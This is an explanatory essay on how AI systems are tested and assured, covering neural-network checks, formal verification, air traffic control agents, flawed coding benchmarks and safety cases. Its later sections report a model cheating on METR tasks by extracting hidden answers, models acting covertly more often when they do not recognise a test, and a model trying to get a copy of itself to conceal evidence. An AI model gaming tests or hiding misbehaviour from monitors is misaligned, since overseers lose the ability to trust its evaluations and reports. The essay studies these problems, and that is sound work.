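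Engineers still have to check everything around the weights. Suppose the training program received altitudes in thousands of feet, but the program in the control room supplies them in feet. The network will run normally but produce meaningless scores. Engineers can catch this by running the same encounters through both programs and comparing the results. They should also confirm that the control room has the same file of weights that the testers used. They could also prove that the multiplication code uses the weights correctly, but this wouldn't show that the weights are good.

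Repairs are harder too. If the formula fails for aircraft with equal velocities, a programmer can find the line responsible and correct it. Wiesbrock points out that a network has no such line. Engineers can add similar encounters to the training data and retrain the network, but the new weights may change the result for any other encounter, so the old test results no longer apply.

### Is the lack of determinism the main problem?

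A common explanation for these difficulties is that AI systems aren't deterministic. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, write in *AI Assurance* that every principle of conventional testing is "built on determinism". They focus mainly on large language models, very large neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Their explanation doesn't fit the conflict-warning network. If its weights stay fixed after training and the computer always does the arithmetic the same way, the network always gives the same encounter the same score.

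A language model can give different answers to the same request. The software usually picks each token partly at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. Engineers can switch off this randomness by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the answers can differ. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

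The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Their software was slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

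Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four language models at temperature zero in 12 settings, covering every combination of two graphics processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the 12 settings.

| Mathematics test | 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 32-bit numbers |
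|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 percentage points | 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 percentage points | 0.12 percentage points |

A tiny rounding difference can change which token the software picks when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Once the software picks a different token, the model continues from different text and may reach a different answer.

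Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because repeating the same multiplication on the same processor gave identical results every time. The lab seems to have the better evidence. Yuan and colleagues compared different settings rather than repeated runs of one setting, so their results fit either explanation. The 1,000 matching answers are hard to explain if timing was the cause.

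The laboratory's method makes results repeatable only on one type of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a method meant to give identical results across different types.

So engineers can restore determinism by giving up some speed. This would help them reproduce failures, but not check whether an answer was right. Badagi and colleagues also point out that one request can have many valid answers, along with many wrong ones that look just as plausible. This argument is stronger, but it concerns the lack of a specification and test oracle, and it would still apply if the model gave the same answer every time. They also warn that a provider may update a model without telling its customers, but an unannounced update would invalidate the test results for an ordinary program too.

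The other serious problem is that a network's output may change unpredictably between the tested inputs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and its contractors, warns that small changes in the input may produce "chaotic changes in output", and contrasts this with deterministic software. The formula's output also changes suddenly, for example when the projected distance falls from 5 nautical miles to 4.99, but engineers know where its answer changes and can test there. A network might warn about a pair 30 nautical miles apart, ignore the same pair at 30.2, and warn again at 30.4, and nobody could predict this by reading the weights.

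### What a valid statistical test needs

Since engineers can't rely on understanding the network, the statistical test has to provide most of the evidence. Nessler and colleagues published their proposal in response to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they criticised for requiring a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality. They want developers to provide:

- a precise description of the domain of use, which they call the technical distribution
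- minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the risks
- a test of those requirements on independent random samples from that domain

The description has to explain how somebody could, at least in theory, collect one random example at a time. For the conflict-warning tool, the procedure might be to pick a random moment from the coming year in a named sector, list every pair of aircraft that would come too close within two minutes if nobody intervened, and choose one pair at random. The description would also have to specify the radars and aircraft types. Engineers who were not involved with the tool should be able to read it and agree on what it means.

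The samples are valid only if no information about them has reached the training process. Engineers can easily leak this information by accident. The tool examines each approaching pair about 20 times, so 1,000 encounters produce about 20,000 snapshots. Suppose the engineers pool all the snapshots and set aside a random fifth for testing. For any snapshot in the test set, the chance that the other 19 from the same encounter are also there is about 0.2¹⁹, or 1 in 19 trillion. Practically every encounter in the test set would therefore also appear in the training data, and the network could do well by memorising them.

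Keeping all the snapshots of an encounter in the same set solves this, but airlines fly many of the same routes at the same times every day, so similar encounters can still end up in both the training and test sets. Testing on traffic from a later month would be safer. Leakage can also happen through people, because engineers who have seen the test data may design the network to suit it. Nessler and colleagues therefore want developers to draw the test samples after training, and they reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a test set exists and a company's sales depend on it, nobody can rule out that information from it will influence the training.

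The proposal sets a sound standard for statistical tests, but it claims too much for them. According to its summary, the difference between a trustworthy AI system and a careless one lies "exclusively" in how precisely developers define its domain and whether they test it there. The 737 MAX is a good counterexample from outside AI, because a statistical test based on Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have contained the same mistake. The proposal does rely on a risk analysis to set the requirements, and that analysis can be wrong. (One of its three authors works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company.)

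As with ordinary programs, testing alone can't show that a network meets a very strict limit. For an ordinary program, engineers can supplement test results with their confidence that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this works for learned components, because that confidence depends on understanding how the system works.

Testing alone may be enough for a tool with a 1% limit, but not for a self-driving car. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has at most one such accident per billion miles, engineers would need about 3 billion miles of driving without one. Bloomfield and Rushby say many people expect self-driving cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

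### Modelling the domain of use

Nessler and colleagues describe the domain of use in words, while Wiesbrock proposes a model of it that a computer can sample from. He starts with an ontology, an organised list of the things that can occur and their properties, then adds how often each occurs and how they depend on each other.

The dependencies are the hard part because nobody could estimate the probability of every combination by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, people supply the overall frequency of each property and describe the dependencies in simple terms, such as "the faster the railway line, the gentler the curves". An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

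For the conflict-warning tool, suppose 10% of conflicts happen during thunderstorms and 30% involve a turn. If the two were unrelated, 3% of conflicts would have both. But pilots turn to avoid storms. If 60% of the conflicts during storms involve a turn, then 6% of all conflicts have both, and a test that ignores the dependency contains half as many of these difficult cases as it should.

Engineers can also use the model to set requirements for particular groups. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. If it misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin but 1 in 50 million with dark skin, and the groups are equally large, its average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit. He therefore wants testers to check the limit for each group separately, using samples drawn from that group.

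He would like engineers to keep dividing the domain until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each part. He admits this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none. So far he has built a simplified railway model and used it in an exploratory research project. A detailed trial on an AI system and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come. The model also depends on people listing everything relevant, so if nobody lists drones, the computer will never generate a test with one.

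### When conditions change

Suppose the network misses 0.5% of conflicts when it goes into use, well below its 1% limit. The airspace managers then move several routes. The network still predicts that aircraft will turn at the old places, so it now misses 5% of the conflicts on the changed routes. Those conflicts are a fifth of the total, so the overall miss rate rises to 1.4%, although nobody has changed the program.

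The formula could also get worse if the new routes had more turns, but engineers could work out why and roughly by how much. With a network, they would have to test again. Nessler and colleagues describe such mismatches between training data and real use as an unsolved problem for certification.

Engineers who tracked only missed conflicts would be slow to notice the change. With two real conflicts a day, the higher miss rate causes only about one extra miss every eight weeks. They should also watch for changes in the traffic, and test again after events such as a new route or radar. Kapusta and colleagues recommend both regular checks and checks after such events, with a plan for them from the start.

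Retraining the network on recent traffic might restore its performance, but the new network would need its own test of at least 299 conflicts. At two conflicts a day, collecting that many would take about five months, so engineers couldn't retrain the network every month and test each version fully on fresh traffic from the same airspace. Nessler and colleagues mainly have in mind "locked" systems, which developers don't change after testing. For systems that adapt themselves during use, they say that no test can establish in advance how the behaviour will develop.

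### What formal proof can do

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a tool called Reluplex to check properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had replaced a very large table of instructions with 45 small networks, each with 300 units. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. Katz and colleagues proved some properties for every input in a stated range and found inputs that violated others.

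A small example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

*y* = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms can be as large as 1, so a quick estimate gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But if *b* is at most 0.5, the second term is at most 0.5, and if *b* is at least 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5. In both cases *y* is at most 1.5, which proves the limit for infinitely many inputs.

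The difficulty is the number of cases. Each unit either passes on a positive sum or replaces a negative one with zero, so 300 units could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Modern tools calculate good limits for large groups of inputs at once and split a group only when necessary.

An annual competition compares these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. These still included the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights and five inputs each. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of its problems were quite narrow, requiring the tools to check only whether changing a single pixel could alter the result.

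The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than no proof. Not every "verified" result in the competition was a proof. One tool reported some properties as satisfied after searching for violations and finding none, and another could use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks.

Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next contest, held in Lisbon, which again compared how fast the tools ran and how large a problem they could handle.

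The main limitation is that somebody has to state the property to be proved, and larger proofs won't remove it. For the conflict-warning network, engineers could try to prove that it always warns about two aircraft that are already too close. They couldn't prove that it will warn about an aircraft that is going to turn, because no formula defines which aircraft those are. For image classifiers, a typical property is that slightly changing the pixels of one picture doesn't change the label. The proof doesn't show that the label was right, or that the same property holds for the next picture.

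### Runtime guards

Engineers don't have to trust the network completely if they run a simple, thoroughly checked program, called a runtime guard, beside it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach for systems that could cause serious harm, because the argument for safety can then rest mainly on the guard.

The old formula would make a good guard for the conflict-warning tool. If the tool warns whenever either the formula or the network does, it can't miss a conflict the formula would catch. In the earlier example of traffic near airports, the formula missed 1.34% of conflicts, so the combined tool misses at most 1.34% in the same traffic, even if the network is useless. If the network catches half the conflicts the formula misses, the figure falls to 0.67%, which meets the 1% limit, but engineers need statistical tests to show that the network achieves this. Controllers also receive the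 false warnings from both programs.

The engineers might instead use the network to hide warnings that it classifies as false. A guard could stop it from hiding any warning once the formula predicts a conflict within 60 seconds. Because positions update every six seconds, controllers would get at least 54 seconds' notice of a conflict between aircraft flying straight, whatever the network did. Someone would still have to check whether 54 seconds is enough.

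A guard can't catch a problem its rule doesn't cover. The formula can't predict a turn, so if the network misses one too, controllers may get little or no warning. The guard and the network also use the same radar data, so a wrong altitude can cause errors in both.

Many systems have no simple guard. To stop a self-driving car from hitting another vehicle, a guard must locate that vehicle, which may require a neural network to recognise it in a camera image. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different systems for this, restricting each to narrow conditions, and adding simpler guards behind the more complex ones. This reduces how much engineers must trust any one network, but networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same images, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

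### What aviation and nuclear regulators advise

Aviation regulators have started to adapt their methods to machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second version of a concept paper on systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks developers for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. Developers must define the operating conditions and keep the test data separate from the training data, much as Nessler and colleagues recommend. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, and proposes to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk applications.

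The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US also published a joint paper in 2024, but it gives general principles rather than a detailed training process. The regulators start from existing nuclear safety practice and consider how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much the AI can do without human involvement. The emphasis probably differs because aviation regulators have to certify individual products, while nuclear regulators judge each system as part of a plant with several other layers of protection.

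None of these publications is binding, but under either approach the conflict-warning network would need less evidence than one that sent instructions directly to aircraft.

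## What happens to the checks when an AI agent chooses its own actions?

The conflict-warning tool leaves every decision to a controller. Suppose its owners now want to install a program that resolves conflicts itself by telling aircraft to turn, climb or descend. Such a program is an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If its behaviour comes from training data, it has all the problems of the neural network. Choosing actions causes further problems, even for an agent that follows written rules.

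### What changes when a system acts

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how many choices an agent has. With 72 headings, in the usual steps of 5 degrees, and about 20 flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, the agent can give each aircraft about 92 simple instructions. With ten aircraft in the sector, it has about 920 choices at any moment and nearly 780 million possible sequences of three instructions.

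Most of those sequences are absurd, and testers can group similar ones. The harder problem is that the operational profile now depends on the agent. An agent that separates aircraft ten minutes ahead will rarely encounter two that are close together, while one that waits until the last moment will encounter them every day. If engineers change the agent, they also change the situations it will face. A general-purpose agent may have no stable profile, because its users might ask it to repair a program one day and plan a conference the next.

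Replaying recorded flights helps little, because the recorded aircraft can't follow new instructions. Mistakes can also build up over a long run. If an agent gives 50 instructions and each has an independent 1% chance of being seriously wrong, it has a 61% chance of finishing without a serious mistake. In practice an agent may correct an early mistake or make it worse, so testers can't use short runs to calculate the result of a long one. OpenAI therefore wants tests to match real use in the mix of tasks and the length of the runs.

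Testers also no longer have an oracle, meaning a known correct answer to compare each output with. The tool's specification gives one correct answer for each pair of aircraft, but two good controllers may separate the same pair in different ways.

Every test relies on the system behaving as it would in use. Volkswagen broke this assumption with ordinary software that cut diesel cars' emissions when it detected a laboratory test. An AI agent may learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone deliberately programming it to.

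### An examination for AI air traffic controllers

Air traffic control colleges examine people, so they have always had to judge performance without a single right answer. Project Bluebird adapted the basic course at NATS to assess machines in the same way. Human trainees spend five months on this course and control traffic in about 30 practice exercises, set in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors can use practical exercises to assess 39 objectives derived from the UK's aviation regulations.

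In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team decided which objectives to apply to agents. They kept safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and part of coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). They left out communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents. Hawk is the rule-based prototype described earlier. Falcon represents each aircraft's planned route as a series of points and heights, tries random variations, and moves towards those that best combine safety with efficiency. Neither agent learned its behaviour from recorded flights, so their difficulties can't come from training data.

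Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the team kept the examination exercises hidden. An instructor watched each agent control three examination exercises for 30 minutes each, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read all three reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no fixed pass mark, and a pattern of errors counted for more than an isolated one.

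In January 2025, Falcon's only satisfactory grade was in coordination, where its developers had built the agreed exit conditions into the problem as a constraint. Hawk received no satisfactory grades. The assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to make short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture, and that three aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels. Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In the August test, every aircraft left at the right level, but Hawk still fell short on safety. The team didn't retest Falcon.

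Falcon and Hawk both failed the safety grade because their instructions didn't always *ensure* separation. Neither agent let aircraft get too close, so both would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted lost separations.

A judgement like this is useful only if examiners broadly agree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (rankings with nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). That is far better than chance, and the instructors agreed as much about agents as about trainees, but they could still disagree about a borderline candidate.

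### What would a pass show?

By the formula for continuous operation, 90 minutes without a loss of separation rules out only rates above about two an hour, at 95% confidence. Human trainees don't get to control traffic alone on that evidence either. They take further courses and then control live traffic under supervision.

Examiners can infer more from a person's performance than from an agent's. Someone who handles three difficult exercises well has usually understood the principles and will cope with a fourth. An agent might handle the same three because its rules happen to suit them. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of readiness for an agent than for a person, but a clear failure is good evidence that either is not ready.

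Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so the August test probably reused the ones on which the developers had already received detailed comments. Some of Hawk's improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises, and a test on new ones would show how much.

An examination also does not cover how people learn to work with a machine. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 of them. Controllers learn where their tools are unreliable and tell each other. One said that at least half the possible conflicts a tool showed were never real, so the controller had to get good at weeding them out. Controllers would need similar knowledge of an agent, and some of it would go out of date whenever engineers revised the agent.

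Kent and colleagues propose an agent, Mallard, designed to address the weakness in safety. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates the next hour with different winds and slow pilots, and checks the effect of losing radio contact for 15 minutes. If resolving one conflict would push an aircraft towards a third, Mallard looks for another combination. They have so far tested it only in simplified scenarios. Both Mallard's predictions and its tests run on Bluebird's digital twin, so a mistake in the twin could cause Mallard to make an error and hide that error from the testers.

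### Cheating and the time horizon

Human examiners are slow and expensive, so AI companies mostly measure their agents with automatic tests. In 2026 several of these measurements turned out to depend heavily on how testers scored the agents.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

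| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tests are reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as a failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for something nobody asked for. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The lowest figure is probably the most relevant for a buyer who wants to know whether the agent will do the job as instructed.

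### Faulty tests of coding ability

An agent can also fail a test because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software. The agent has to correct a fault without seeing the tests used to judge its work. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. This review didn't cover the other 362 problems.

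The most common flaw was that tests rejected correct solutions for differing in some detail from the original programmer's. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce part of some problems or solutions, so the models must have seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer examination. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

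The best models' score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Models could pass some broken tasks with incomplete work because the tests were too weak to reject it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that another organisation, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The models had certainly improved, but the score doesn't show by how much.

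### Accuracy without the disputed cases

These difficulties also arise in simpler uses of AI. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Eight reasonable versions of the set-up matched human coders' labels 68.2% to 70.3% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the versions disagreed on how to label 24.3% of the questions.

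Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight versions agreed. The standard version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. All eight versions still disagreed with the human coders on 191 of those questions. The versions use the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, much like the agreement of two programs copied from each other.

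Human review has the same problem. Yorke tested a rule that sent a label to a person whenever its score, taken from the model's probabilities, fell below 0.99. Depending on the version, the rule selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels. Readers therefore learn little from the statement "people check uncertain cases" unless they also know how the system identifies those cases. Yorke reviewed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that the relevant passages did not specifically address the effect of leaving out disputed cases.

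### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, in the reasoning they produce before acting. When the researchers edited this reasoning to make the models less aware of being tested, the models acted covertly more often. Part of the improvement may therefore apply only to tests.

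Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real runs for tests, it will break the rule in 1% of test runs and 4.5% of real ones. These figures are invented, but they show why extra testing doesn't help. After 100,000 more tests, the engineers would have a precise estimate of the 1% rate, but they still wouldn't know that the rate in real use was 4.5%.

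METR noticed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It was still somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR might worry more if a later model behaved much better, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. By the measure described earlier, a clean result is weak evidence of good behaviour if a model that hides its misbehaviour is about as likely to pass as one that doesn't misbehave.

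### Staged release and monitoring

If tests before release can't establish how an agent will behave, developers can release it gradually and watch what it does. Testing also needs safeguards, because in 2026 agents under test reached real computer systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. Models first run in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments without live internet access. OpenAI's employees then use them for practical work, and finally the public uses them. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox to find holes in it.

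Each stage gives engineers data from more realistic work, but small stages miss rare problems. If an agent does serious damage in one run out of 10,000, employees have a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. The public will also ask for things that employees never tried.

Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI monitors whole runs as well as single actions, because a series of permitted actions can still lead to something harmful. After incidents with one long-running model, the company paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI says better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and tests built from past failures may miss new kinds of failure.

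Monitoring also depends on the agent's reasoning and actions remaining visible. METR reports that in one incident OpenAI shared with it, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR argues that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. As a condition of METR's own access, OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this didn't alter its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

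Organisations combine these methods in different ways. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and distinguished four kinds of trust, based on operation, engineering, statistics and containment. They propose that safeguards have to match the authority an organisation gives its AI. This is sensible, but they leave testing it to later studies.

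### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year the AI company Anthropic published sketches of such arguments, called safety cases. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible.

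Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers adapted the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases are begun when a model is nearly ready for release, and then argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe relies on careful decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of it. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

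Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt, an AI researcher who thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The reply is reasonable in principle, but the Nimrod case shows that even engineers in an established safety industry don't always collect that evidence.

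*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026, partly addresses the complaint about timing. It would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

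Some of the guidelines deal directly with the measurement failures. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track how often it recognises tests, and stop if that passes set limits. They also should not show the model's written reasoning to the automatic graders used in training, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions when it writes out its reasoning. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, so a developer would still need a separate argument for release. By November, OpenAI said it had added safety cases to its process. It also said its internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The cases would be more convincing if the reviewers had less to lose from a delay.

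### What the three checks can still do

Engineers still have to check how data is handled. For an air traffic agent, they must confirm that it receives the right aircraft positions and that each instruction reaches the right aircraft. For a coding test, they must find out whether the problems or solutions were in the training data. They also need complete records of what the agent did, and OpenAI recommends keeping these where nobody, including the agent, can alter them.

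The implementation check works well on the ordinary software around the agent. The owners of the air traffic agent could add a guard that blocks any instruction to an aircraft outside the sector. Its rule fits in a sentence, so engineers can read the code, test the boundaries and perhaps prove the guard correct, however unpredictable the agent is. The program that scores the agent needs the same check. If testers had given SWE-bench's scoring program a second correct solution that used a different function name, they would have found that it rejected correct work.

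Statistical tests are still useful for narrow tasks with a clear result. If testers draw 299 traffic scenarios at random from a defined sector and the agent controls all of them without losing separation, they can claim with 95% confidence that it loses separation in at most 1% of such scenarios. They should decide beforehand what counts as cheating, which cases they may exclude and which version they are testing. At 30 minutes each, the scenarios amount to about 150 hours of traffic, which a simulator could run quickly. But the simulator can count only lost separations, so an instructor would have to watch all 150 hours to find out whether the agent *ensured* separation.
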